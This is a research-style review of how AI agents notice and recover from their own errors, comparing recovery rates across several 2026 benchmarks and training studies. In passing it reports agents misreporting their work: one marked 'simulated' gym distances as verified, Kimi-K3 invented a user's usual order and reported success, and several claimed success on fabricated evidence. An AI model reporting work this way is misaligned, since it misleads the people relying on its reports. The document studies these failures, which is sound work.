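Hazard could seem to fall on longer tasks simply because an agent's step count grows more slowly than the time a person needs. Suppose a task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent only four times as many steps, and the agent's hazard per step stays constant. Its success rate, plotted against human minutes, will then follow a Weibull curve with k at about 0.6, because 10^0.6 is about 4. This is Hamilton's typical value, even though the example includes no recovery and no mixture of easy and hard tasks.

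The exchange rate also seems to vary along the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 human minutes. Read as survival, this would mean that an agent hardly ever fails between the second minute of a task and the thirtieth, and then starts failing again. Much more likely, METR's 30-minute tasks are not much harder for AI than its 2-minute ones, for reasons unrelated to how long anyone works on them.

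Allowing for the flat stretch improved predictions of held-out results on all twelve measures the researchers tried. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4. Recent agents have far longer horizons, but Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks could also contain flat or steep stretches. If so, a sudden jump in an agent's horizon might be due more to the tasks than to the agent.

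Counting the agent's own steps would avoid the conversion, but the count would again include the steps used for repairs. Wang and colleagues distinguish the length a task requires from the length a run reaches, and note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. If we used eighty as the task's length, an agent that made many mistakes and recovered would seem to have completed a longer task than one that made none.

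## Recovery in agents' ordinary runs

Pass-or-fail results don't show how many of its errors an agent repairs, so someone has to read the runs. The most direct method is to let agents work without help, mark their errors, and see which ones they resolve. Several teams did this in 2026 and found recovery rates from 0% to 71%, though much of that spread comes from how they counted.

### Labeling an error

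Duan and colleagues describe an agent searching for a flight on Delta's website. At step 3 it clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure city box, and at step 4 it typed "SEA" there. It noticed the problem at step 5, and at step 8 it reopened Delta's site to continue the search.

A labeler has to find three steps in a run like this. The *onset* is the step where the error first appears, here step 3. *Recognition* is the first step where the agent admits the problem or clearly tries to fix it, here step 5. *Recovery* is the first step that shows the evidence the labelers specified for that error, such as Delta's search page being open again. Here that is step 8, five steps after the onset.

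Two language models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, separately labeled the runs. Three researchers then checked every label. Where the models' labels differed, the researchers reread the whole run and chose a label through discussion. They could see the models' labels, which may have influenced them, and they probably missed any error that both models had missed.

### How often agents recover

The resulting dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs. Agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) on desktop tasks, such as editing documents and spreadsheets, and from 66 of 201 (32.8%) on web tasks.

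In the simple model of how error and repair rates combine, repairing 54.8% of errors makes an agent's horizon about 2.2 times as long as it would be without repairs.

The lower recovery rate on websites than on desktop software may reflect differences in the agents and records rather than in how hard it is to recover. The desktop runs came from agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, whose recovery rates differed a good deal, while the Web runs came from GPT-5 in a different scaffold. The Web records also had no screenshots, so labelers had to use later messages and details of the elements the agent had selected to confirm what was in a box on a page, and they may have missed some recoveries.

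When agents did recover, they usually did so quickly, in a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. These medians leave out every error that was still unresolved when the run ended, including any that the agent would have fixed with more time, so they presumably reflect the easier errors.

Duan and colleagues also looked at whether agents finished their tasks in the 727 runs that contained errors. Agents finished 60.0% of the time when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none.

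Partial recovery looks useless here, perhaps because one unresolved error can make a task fail however many others the agent fixes. But only runs with at least two errors can count as partial recoveries, and tasks that produce several errors are probably harder to begin with. The labeled errors also don't fully explain which runs succeed. Agents failed in 40% of the runs where they had fixed every labeled error, so something else must have gone wrong. They succeeded in a fifth of the runs where they had fixed none, so some of those errors can't have mattered much.

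If an agent had already recovered from an error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that run, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues think agents may reuse what worked before. That may be true, but we would expect an agent that has recovered from typing in the wrong box to do well the second time even if it had learned nothing, because it has already shown that it can recover from that sort of error.

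A much smaller model recovered far less often. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026), a paper on training agents to recover from errors, first measured how well Qwen3-8B recovered without that training. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged each run three times. It found errors in 84% of the runs and judged that the agent later recovered from 18.7% of its wrong steps. The agent recovered from all its errors in 14.2% of the runs that had any.

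That last figure was 18.0% on tasks that involved calling functions over several turns, but only 3.4% on customer-service conversations. The agent repaired nearly the same share of wrong steps in both sets (19.2% and 17.5%), but the conversations contained more errors. An agent that recovers from each error 17.5% of the time, independently of the others, will recover from both of two errors only about 3% of the time.

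### After the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs and released many of their labels as a benchmark called TRAVERSE. The runs were 1,851 attempts at tasks in a text terminal, 565 at software engineering tasks and 102 at analyses of biological data.

They counted a step as a mistake only if it committed the agent to something (merely reading a file didn't count), was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Two people independently looked for the first such step in each run. Their agreement was good but imperfect, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement).

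Rahman and colleagues count an agent as having recovered if it eventually solves the task, without determining when a particular mistake stopped mattering. By this standard, agents recovered in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake. The researchers also used language models to review the agents' reasoning. According to these reviews, the agent never noticed its first mistake in 38.5% of these runs. When an agent did notice, an error message had usually alerted it. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

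Results differed sharply between kinds of task, which the averages don't show. In software engineering, agents overlooked the first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks. In "computer use", the paper's name for the terminal tasks, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks.

Rahman and colleagues attribute this to feedback. Software projects often come with tests, which can expose an error and confirm the fix even if the agent never works out what it did wrong. An agent in a terminal may see that something has failed without having a good way to check its repair. This explanation is plausible, and it fits METR's runs, where Kwa and colleagues saw agents struggle without clear feedback. But nobody tested it by adding or removing feedback, and the two sets of tasks differ in other ways, including difficulty.

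Alternatively, the software mistakes may have done less harm. The published percentages imply that agents solved about 77% of the software tasks when annotators found no mistake, only about five percentage points more than when they found one. On the terminal tasks, the success rate was about 52% without a mistake and 19% with one. The small gap on software tasks could mean that the agents were excellent at recovering, or that many of their mistakes never seriously threatened the task.

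If Soares's argument is right, agents owe much of their success on long tasks to recovery. In these runs, about 30% of the successes included a flagged mistake (44% in software tasks and 23% in terminal tasks). Of the failed runs, 43% contained no single mistake that annotators could identify. Those failures built up gradually, so a method that looks for a first mistake is of little use for studying them.

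### Do errors breed errors?

After a correct step, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time on software engineering tasks and 5.3% on terminal tasks. After a wrong step, the error rates were 40.4% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues take this to mean that errors spread.

Some of the difference could arise even if errors don't spread. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong in nine runs out of ten and 40% wrong in the tenth, perhaps because the task is too hard for it. Suppose also that no step affects the next. If we pool runs of equal length, the next step is wrong 3.5% of the time after a correct step and 33% of the time after a wrong one. The rate is higher after a wrong step mainly because that step probably came from a bad run.

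The labeling rules can also create streaks of errors. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled 8,509 steps taken by agents using tools. Once an agent made an error, the experts marked every later step that depended on it as wrong, until the agent corrected the error or moved on to something unrelated. This sensibly avoids crediting work built on a false result, but it counts an uncorrected error again at every dependent step. If other labelers do something similar, even informally, their next-step error rates will partly measure how long errors go uncorrected.

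Errors very probably spread to some extent, since an agent that believes something false will act on it, but we can't tell from the raw rates how large the effect is. An agent that returns to correct steps also hasn't necessarily recovered. In about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, labelers had marked the last step as correct.

### Evidence that agents leave unused

An agent could fail to recover because the run contains no evidence of its error. Wang and colleagues looked for such evidence in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 (72%), something contradicted the error before the failure appeared. In 41 of those 68, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms remarked that the distances were "simulated" and then reported the gyms as verified.

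An agent, tool or check flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the damage. The agents typically made a new plan that changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the error, so they soon ended up in the same loop.

For each run, Wang and colleagues recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. This excluded any fault that an agent had fully repaired, so the complete absence of successful repairs counts less against agents' ability to recover. In 11 runs they placed the fault later than human labelers had, usually because the agents had fixed the error the labelers chose and then failed because of another. Some agents also lost the chance to recover. In more than half of the 29 runs by one system, Magentic-One, a content filter stopped the run and the scaffold, rather than an agent, wrote the final answer.

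Testing whether unused evidence explains failure requires comparing failed runs with successful ones. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 610 successful and 1,184 failed runs on terminal tasks. A language model drafted the labels, and people reviewed each run and made the final decisions. In one failed run, the agent ran a command at step 2 that should have moved it into a project's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong place, and the first error message did not appear until step 23, when the agent tried to save its work.

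In the failed runs, the error that decided the outcome typically came at step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared at around step 16. Successful and failed runs contained visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%). But when there were signals, agents responded to at least one in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones.

This comparison favors the successful runs. In a failed run, Zhao and colleagues counted only responses that came before the error became unrecoverable, typically at around step 12. A successful run never reaches that point, so the agent has the whole run to respond. Labelers also judged an error unrecoverable when they saw that the agent never recovered from it. The gap is probably real, since *CodeTracer* also found agents that collected the right evidence and failed to act on it, but it is likely smaller than the difference between 92%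 and 37%.

Only 18% of the failing agents gave up soon after the error became unrecoverable. Another 24% went on repairing the wrong problem, for a median of 21 more steps, and 15% kept repeating the same approach. Most of the rest ran checks that could no longer change the result, or claimed success based on evidence they had made up. Agents commonly persist in these ways, but this isn't persistence in Nagel's sense, which requires a system to change what it does in a way that brings it back toward its goal.

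### Why the rates differ

On terminal tasks, Rahman and colleagues found a mistake in 23% of successful runs, while Zhao and colleagues found that agents had recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs they studied. Both teams took many of their runs from the same collection, *CodeTracer* (2026), so differences between the agents are unlikely to explain most of the gap. Zhao and colleagues count any problematic step as an error, even a brief slip, whereas Rahman and colleagues count only steps that lead away from a solution.

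The stricter count fits Soares's argument better. If an agent mistypes a command and immediately retypes it, its success hardly depends on skill at recovery. But the software results suggest that even the stricter count includes some mistakes that never seriously threatened the agent's success.

*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) uses an even looser definition. It compares each run with a path that a person took through the same task and treats any departure from that path as something to recover from. Its two agents recovered from 36% and 31% of their departures. But an agent can depart from the path without making an error if it finds a different route that works just as well. Fan and colleagues avoid a similar problem by giving labelers a third option, "neutral", for reasonable exploration that leads nowhere, such as opening two wrong files before finding the right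 one.

The studies also differ in what they count and in which runs they include:

| Study | What it counts | When it counts as recovered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, desktop | Each error | The error no longer blocks the task | 54.8% |
| Duan and colleagues, Web | Each error | The error no longer blocks the task | 32.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Each run with a mistake | The agent solves the task | 30.5% |
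| Li and Cai | Each wrong step | A later step corrects it | 18.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Each successful run | The agent recovered from at least one error | 71% |
| Wang and colleagues | The main fault in each failed run | A response removes the damage | 0% |

Suppose an agent makes two errors, fixes the first and fails because of the second. Duan and colleagues would record one recovery out of two, while Rahman and colleagues would record a failure to recover. If the agent had fixed neither error but still passed the final test, Rahman and colleagues would have recorded a recovery. Final success is easier to check than whether the agent fixed each error, but it provides less information about any particular error.

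Counting wrong steps instead of errors also changes the recovery rate. Suppose an agent makes two errors. It fixes the first after one wrong step but never fixes the second, which spoils nine steps. The agent has recovered from half of its errors but only a tenth of its wrong steps.

The labels are another source of error. In Fan and colleagues' study, two experts agreed on 89.1% of steps, but three leading language models agreed with the experts' final labels on only 66.9% to 72.1%. Rahman and colleagues asked six models to find the first mistake in failed runs. The best picked the right step in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of terminal runs, though the models often came within a few steps.

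Models also err in opposite directions when they label runs. On the software runs, about two in five of those that GPT-5.5 flagged as failures were correct, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the real failures. A recovery rate based on one model's labels could therefore be much too high or too low, depending on the model. Li and Cai relied on a single model, as did Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues had Claude label each run once and report no check of agreement between human labelers. The step they identified as the origin of the fault was within one step of an independent human label in 59% of the runs they could compare.

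Human annotators have a different weakness, hindsight. Those who annotated TRAVERSE's biology runs could see both the correct answer and the agent's answer. Annotators who know that a run failed may look harder for mistakes in it, which would make recovery seem rarer than it is. Rahman and colleagues describe their findings on recovery and noticing as directional because these findings rest on smaller samples than the rest of the paper.

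These rates do not measure the best agents at the end of 2026. Most of the runs come from models released in 2025, and the runs are short. Those in TRAVERSE average 28 steps for software tasks and 33 for terminal tasks, far less work than a project that would take a person a week.

### Does recovery lead to success?

In ReInBench, agents that recovered from all their errors finished their tasks about three times as often as agents that recovered from none. Differences in task difficulty could also produce this pattern, so the result doesn't show that recovery tripled the agents' chances of finishing.

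Suppose agents make errors in 100 runs on easy tasks and 100 runs on hard ones. They recover in 80 of the easy runs and 20 of the hard ones. Whether or not they recover, they finish 70% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones. Across all runs, 58 of the 100 with a recovery succeed, compared with 22 of the 100 without one. These rates are close to the 60.0% and 20.6% in ReInBench, even though recovery makes no difference to success on either kind of task in this example.

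Recovery must make some difference, because the charity's agent can't send correct letters from a scrambled spreadsheet unless it repairs or bypasses the damage. But we can't tell from the comparison how much of the threefold gap comes from recovery and how much from easy tasks having errors that are easy to fix.

Within each domain in TRAVERSE, agents recovered about as often whether or not they noticed their first mistake. The recovery rate in software was 76% in both cases, and in the terminal it was 18% with noticing and 16% without. Pooling all the runs misleadingly shows a lower recovery rate for agents that noticed, because most of the noticing happened on terminal tasks, where agents seldom recovered either way.

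*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be. One agent attempted two bug fixes ten times each, and succeeded nine times on the first and once on the second. A predictor could ignore what happens in each run and simply give every attempt at the second task a higher risk of failure. Given one failed and one successful run picked at random from all twenty, it would rank them correctly 90% of the time, counting ties as half correct. If both runs came from the same task, it would do no better than chance.

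When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task, methods based on the early part of a run could barely predict which attempts would fail, scoring between 0.50 and 0.55, where 0.50 is chance. The signal grew stronger later in the run. So a pattern that separates successes from failures across a whole benchmark, such as responding to error messages, may do little to explain why one attempt succeeded and another didn't.

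An error can also go unrecovered because the run failed, rather than the other way around. Duan and colleagues count an error as unrecovered if the agent hasn't resolved it by the end of the run. An agent that wrongly announces at step 10 that it has finished will leave its latest error unrecovered, but it failed because it stopped too soon. Under Rahman and colleagues' definition, recovery and success are the same thing in any run with a mistake, so one can't cause the other.

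Comparing repeated attempts at the same task removes most differences in difficulty, but not all, because agents make different errors on different attempts. An agent may mistype a file name in one attempt and delete a database in the next, and it would be more likely to recover from the first error and finish the task. A fair test has to introduce the same error in every attempt.

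## Recovery when agents are placed in a failed state

Researchers can start every attempt from the same error by inserting it themselves. In the online shop, they could make the wrong edit, add it to the agent's record of its own actions, and let the agent continue from there. Even an agent that would have opened the right file first then has to deal with the wrong edit, so its skill at avoiding that mistake no longer helps it.

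The error can be artificial or one that an agent made in an earlier run. Artificial errors are easy to produce in large numbers but may not resemble the mistakes agents make, so *ParaRecover* uses both. To replay a real error, researchers reset the computer, repeat the recorded actions up to the wrong step or a little past it, and hand control to an agent. A replayed failure also suits Nagel's idea of persistence, because we already know the error can lead to failure if nobody corrects it.

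### Replaying 619 failed runs

Hu and colleagues built a test of this kind, OS-RecoveryEval, from the failures of six models on a simulated personal computer. The 184 tasks include reordering someone's usual meal and listing their recurring payments, and a run takes about 60 steps on average. Each agent attempted every task three times. When all three attempts failed, the researchers kept the one that came closest to success, which gave them 619 failed runs.

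Ten graduate students traced each failure to its root cause. The team corrected any unrelated mistakes before that point, so each run contained a single error. They then replayed the runs and stopped them 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the error, which produced 2,250 states. The agent that had originally failed took over from each state. It could see only its 20 most recent screenshots, so 25 steps after the error it could no longer see the screen where it had gone wrong.

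Each agent worked from each state three times, with different instructions each time. In the first condition, the researchers told it only to continue the task. In the second, they told it that an earlier step contained an error that had caused the task to fail. In the third, they also identified the step, the application and the type of error.

| Agent | States | Noticed the error, no hint | Recovered, no hint | Recovered, told an error exists | Recovered, told where it is |
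|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 69 | 37.7% | 21.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 33.1% | 23.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 30.9% | 12.0% | 18.3% | 31.4% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 28.1% | 4.6% | 6.4% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 571 | 19.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 20.2% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

A run counted as a recovery only if the agent went on to meet every requirement of the task. A language model judged this, and also judged from the agent's written reasoning whether the agent had noticed the error. When people checked 245 of the runs, they and the model each counted 29 recoveries, but only 22 of these were the same runs. The overall recovery rates are therefore probably about right, but a difference of a few runs means little.

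Agents recovered less often when more steps had passed since the error. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered from 29.4% of states immediately after the error and 18.8% of states 15 steps after it, while GPT 5.5's recovery rate fell from 25.9% to 14.3%. At 25 steps, no agent recovered from any of the 180 states. Hu and colleagues think the main reason is that the agents could no longer see the screen where the error happened.

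That is plausible, but there is little evidence that recovery suddenly collapses at 25 steps. The three weakest agents accounted for 161 of the 180 states at 25 steps, while GPT 5.5 had two and Claude Opus 4.8 had seven. Agents recovered from only five of the 247 states at 20 steps. If recovery were equally likely at both depths, all five recoveries would fall in the 20-step group about 6% of the time.

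### Noticing, locating and repairing

The three conditions help show why recovery fails. If an agent fails without a hint but succeeds when told that an error exists, it had trouble detecting the error. If it succeeds only when also told where the error is, it had trouble locating it. If it still fails, it couldn't repair the damage or couldn't finish the task afterward.

The three strongest agents, GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3, recovered from 69 of their 383 failed states without a hint. Telling them that an error existed raised this to 93, and telling them where it was raised it to 141. Finding the error therefore seems to have held them back about twice as much as noticing that there was one, although the last hint also named the type of error. Even with that hint, they failed in the remaining 242 states, or 63%.

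Different hints helped with different errors. When agents were placed in the state immediately after an error and given no hint, 33 of their 48 recoveries were from slips such as clicking the wrong button, which usually show on the screen at once. Neither hint increased the number of recoveries from slips. Telling agents that an error existed helped mostly with misperceptions. (In one run, EvoCUA-32B waited 96 times for a command to finish, though it had never managed to enter it.) Telling agents where the error was helped mostly with bad plans, and no agent recovered from a planning error without a hint.

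Kimi-K3 made one such error when it had to reorder a user's usual meal from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. It searched for the restaurant instead of opening the user's past orders, then invented a "usual" order and reported success, and every screen it saw along the way looked normal.

Finding the source of an error often wasn't enough. In 1,539 states, the error had spread beyond the application where it began. Agents went back to that application in 33% of runs without a hint, 39% when they knew an error existed and 93% when they knew where it was. But under all three conditions, agents recovered in only about one in ten of the runs where they went back. Most of these runs came from the weaker agents, which rarely finish such tasks even from a fresh start.

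Failures with full information also aren't necessarily due to poor repair. After fixing the error, the agent still had to finish a task that it had already failed three times, and it could easily make another mistake. A useful comparison is how often the agent succeeds when restarted from just before its error. Bang and colleagues tested this with EvoCUA-32B on tasks it had failed. With only a few tries allowed, it succeeded more often from just before the error than from the beginning, so getting back to a good state would have improved its chances.

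Bang and colleagues also found that agents could recover from disruptions more often than they did unprompted. Without instructions to return to its earlier state, EvoCUA-32B did so less than 1% of the time, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did poorly. When the researchers told agents to restore the earlier state and showed them what it looked like, the success rate rose by about 18 percentage points on average.

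The unprompted rates are low partly because the test gives no credit for finishing the task by another route. Adding a deliberate recovery stage also made little difference to success on whole tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8% and EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%, and both changes could be due to chance.

### Why ordinary recovery should be higher

OS-RecoveryEval almost certainly understates how often these agents recover in ordinary work, because it contains only runs in which they had already failed to recover. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 100 runs and recovers in 80. Only the other 20 can enter the test. If the agent takes over those runs and recovers in four, its measured recovery rate is 20%, although it recovers 80% of the time in ordinary work.

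The selection was stricter, since a task counted only if the agent failed it three times out of three. If GPT 5.5 made an error on its first attempt and repaired it on its second, the test excluded that error. Hu and colleagues also left out states from after the error had become explicit, which should have been easier to recover from. Correcting the agents' earlier mistakes would have made recovery somewhat easier, but probably not by enough to offset these exclusions.

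The bias is probably largest for the best agents, because they have already repaired most of the errors they can repair. GPT 5.5 could therefore repair the great majority of its errors in normal use and still score 21.7% here. That figure also isn't comparable with the 54.8% that Duan and colleagues found on desktop tasks, because they counted errors in ordinary runs whether or not the agent fixed them.

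### Inheriting another agent's failure

Testing an agent on other agents' failures reduces this bias, because the errors weren't selected for being ones it couldn't fix. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, by Bu and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud, does this with a benchmark called GUI-RobustEval, whose 1,216 test cases come from the failed runs of 12 desktop agents. The tested agent takes over up to five steps after the error.

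One of the stronger agents, Qwen3-VL-Plus, recognized the error immediately in 65.4% of cases. It finished 46.1% of tasks when it took over one step after the error and 33.5% when it took over five steps after. GPT 5.1 recognized 33.9% of errors and finished 16.5% of tasks when it took over after one step and 11.2% after five.

An agent can understand what went wrong and still fail because it clicks in the wrong place, which explains some of GPT 5.1's trouble. When GPT 5.1 made the plans and a second model, Jedi-7B, worked out where to click, GPT 5.1 noticed errors about as often as before (34.6%), but success one step after the error rose from 16.5% to 44.2%.

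As in OS-RecoveryEval, recovery depended heavily on the type of error. Agents finished the task in 45.4% of cases after a typing error and 43.1% after choosing the wrong button, but in only 16.7% after misunderstanding the task and 12.7% after working on the wrong file or part of a document.

Taking over mid-run might be difficult even if nothing has gone wrong. *ContinuityBench* can measure that difficulty separately by interrupting a run and resuming it with more or less information about what came before. Bu and colleagues may have made a similar comparison. In their results, they describe "depth 0" as a history with no error, and Qwen3-VL-Plus finished 55.1% of tasks at that depth, nine percentage points more than one step after an error. However, their account of how they built the test implies that depth 0 already includes the wrong step.

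*Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), from the AI company Letta, describes an earlier experiment. Letta collected runs in which a weak model, gpt-4o-mini, had failed tasks in a text terminal, and asked five stronger models to take over. Those models solved an average of 26.3% of the full set of tasks when they started fresh, but only 11.2% of the failed tasks when they continued from gpt-4o-mini's runs. Part of this drop may be because the tasks that gpt-4o-mini failed were harder than average.

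The ranking changed too. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first of the five models from a fresh start but third at recovery, while GPT-5 scored only 20.2% from a fresh start but ranked first at recovery. The related workshop paper, *Recovery-Bench*, concludes that recovery is a distinct measure of performance. Five models from 2025 are too few to establish that, but the result is a good reason not to infer how well an agent recovers from its fresh-start score.

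### How past mistakes affect new steps

Letta also varied what the new agent knew about the failed run. Agents that inherited only the altered files did worse than agents starting fresh. Those also given a summary of the earlier actions did worse still, and those given the full list of actions did worst. A record of what went wrong can lead an agent into further mistakes, even though one might expect it to help.

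Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied this effect with a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. For example, if the total was 40 and the word stood for −12, the correct answer was 28.

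Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The models also became less accurate on later turns, possibly because the conversation was longer or because it contained more of their own mistakes.

To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if a planted mistake had made the total 50 instead of 40 and the next number was −12, the correct answer was 38. The score therefore measured whether earlier mistakes caused new ones, not whether the model repaired the earlier ones.

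Accuracy on turn 100 fell as the share of planted mistakes rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call "self-conditioning". Streaks of wrong steps in ordinary runs are much weaker evidence that errors cause further errors, because they could arise from some runs being harder than others. Here, the researchers set the number of mistakes in each history and kept the task the same.

Using a larger model solved only one of the two problems. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) were still almost perfectly accurate on turn 100 when the history contained no mistakes, but they became less accurate when it contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to continue text in a likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

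Reasoning made a large difference. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were about as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Reinforcement learning may have made them less inclined to continue the pattern and more inclined to aim for the right answer. Or earlier errors may not have affected them because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the conversation and they worked on each turn afresh. Sinha and colleagues read some of the reasoning and found that it didn't refer to previous answers.

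Telling models to check their earlier work didn't fully solve the problem. Showing them only the most recent turns helped, but this is easy to do when the model needs only the latest total. The charity's agent might need to look back 30 steps to find out why its donors' names don't match their gifts.

Later work suggests that reasoning reduces the effect but doesn't always remove it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) showed 11 reasoning models failed attempts at math, science, programming and puzzle problems, then tested them on the same problems. Seeing the failed attempts made errors more likely, and the new solutions resembled the failed ones. The effect was strongest in small open models and weaker in the leading models. Labeling an attempt as wrong generally didn't stop a model from making similar errors. These models saw whole failed solutions rather than just wrong totals, which may have given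 them more to imitate.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) also found that models often repeated the particular wrong answers they had seen, and did so more as the number of mistakes grew. The researchers had chosen these wrong answers at random, so the models weren't simply making the errors they would have made anyway.

We know less about how strong this effect is in agents doing realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures. The estimates are rough because an agent that repeats an unsuccessful search may be copying its past behavior or may have no better idea.

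### Correcting the record and the world

Deleting an agent's past mistakes from its history may stop them from misleading it, but may also remove its only evidence of what it needs to repair. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) tested this with 319 states in which an agent had saved a wrong value. In one condition, the researchers rewrote the history so that the agent seemed to have saved the right value, but left the wrong one in place. This hurt recovery. If the charity's agent reads that it sorted the donors correctly, it has little reason to open the spreadsheet and check.

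*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided this mismatch by restoring the history and the files together. Its scaffold saves both throughout a run. An agent that is stuck can choose an earlier point to return to and write a note to carry back about what it has learned. On 82 long engineering tasks, both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini succeeded more often with this tool than when they continued from the damaged state or started over with notes from earlier attempts.

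In these runs, the agent still had to recognize that it was stuck and choose a point from before the error, but the scaffold did the repair. The result is therefore good evidence that easier repairs help agents finish long tasks, but weaker evidence about how well agents make repairs themselves.

### Training agents to repair

Hu and colleagues also tested whether an agent, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, could learn to recover. Before training, it completed 9.2% of their tasks from a fresh start and recovered from two of its 571 failed states. To make training examples, they joined tasks from another benchmark into longer ones, collected agents' failures on them and asked the model to repair the errors. They gave it increasingly specific hints until it succeeded, and used a stronger model if it never did. They then removed the hints and trained the model on 8,577 successful repairs.

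The trained model recovered from 10.3% of its original failed states, up from 0.35%, and detected the error in 31.9% of them, up from 19.8%. It also completed 24.5% of tasks from a fresh start. When the researchers instead trained the original model on the same amount of text from error-free successes, it completed 13.8% of tasks from a fresh start, but its recovery rate stayed at 0.35%.

At least for this fairly weak model, then, practice at doing tasks correctly didn't teach it to repair tasks that had gone wrong. Practice at repair also improved its ordinary performance more than practice at doing tasks correctly did. This may be because its ordinary failures often involved mistakes that it could now fix. But we can't credit the whole improvement to better recovery, because each repair also included ordinary work on the rest of the task, and the stronger model had supplied more than a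 fifth of the examples.

The trained model recovered from 26 of Kimi-K3's 175 failed states, while Kimi-K3 itself recovered from 21, although Kimi-K3 is much better at the tasks from a fresh start. The gap could be chance, and the comparison was unfair to Kimi-K3 because the test included only tasks that it had failed three times. When the trained model took over the Sweetgreen order, it opened the user's past orders, found that half of them included a Kale Caesar salad, and completed the order correctly.

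An agent can also score well on these tests by assuming too readily that something is wrong. Hu and colleagues trained another version of the model on tasks they had checked less carefully. It recovered from 13.0% of failed states, more than the main version, but completed only 17.2% of tasks from a fresh start. They found that it tended to redo earlier work indiscriminately. This helps when every state contains an error, but in ordinary work it wastes steps and can spoil correct work.

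Bu and colleagues found that both the kind and the number of repair examples mattered. They trained a small model on 100,000 examples of people doing desktop work. The model then finished 10.4% of the tasks it took over after an error. Replacing a tenth of the examples with ones of people correcting their own mistakes raised this only to 11.5%. Replacing the same share with corrections of agents' mistakes raised it to 19.5%, probably because agents and people tend to make different kinds of mistakes.

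A related experiment varied the share of repair examples in the training data and measured success on ordinary desktop tasks from a fresh start. The model did best when repairs made up 10% of its training examples, with a success rate of 21.4%. At 30%, its success rate fell to 14.8%, lower than with no repair examples.

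## Fewer errors or better repair

Agents now make fewer errors and repair a larger share of the ones they make. Making fewer errors appears to have contributed somewhat more to their improvement, though the evidence is limited. The clearest figures come from two models released in 2025 and probably understate the contribution of repair.

### What METR counted in failed runs

When Kwa and colleagues credited longer horizons partly to a better ability to adapt to mistakes, they based this on reading failed runs. They took 31 random failures by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and assigned each a cause:

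| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong mental math or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Repeating an action that has just failed is a clear sign of poor recovery, and the fall from 12 to 2 is too large to explain by chance. The number of runs abandoned too early doubled, but that might be chance.

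We can't work out either model's error rate or repair rate from these numbers. The two samples also come from different tasks. Kwa and colleagues point out that o1 succeeded at more tasks, so its failures were on harder ones. When one cause of failure almost disappears, the others must also make up a larger share of the remaining failures. If we leave out failures from repeated actions, giving up early accounts for 8 of GPT-4's other 19 failures (42%) and 16 of o1's other 30 (53%), a much smaller change. If o1 failed about half as many tasks as GPT-4, the two models gave up early on about the same number of tasks.

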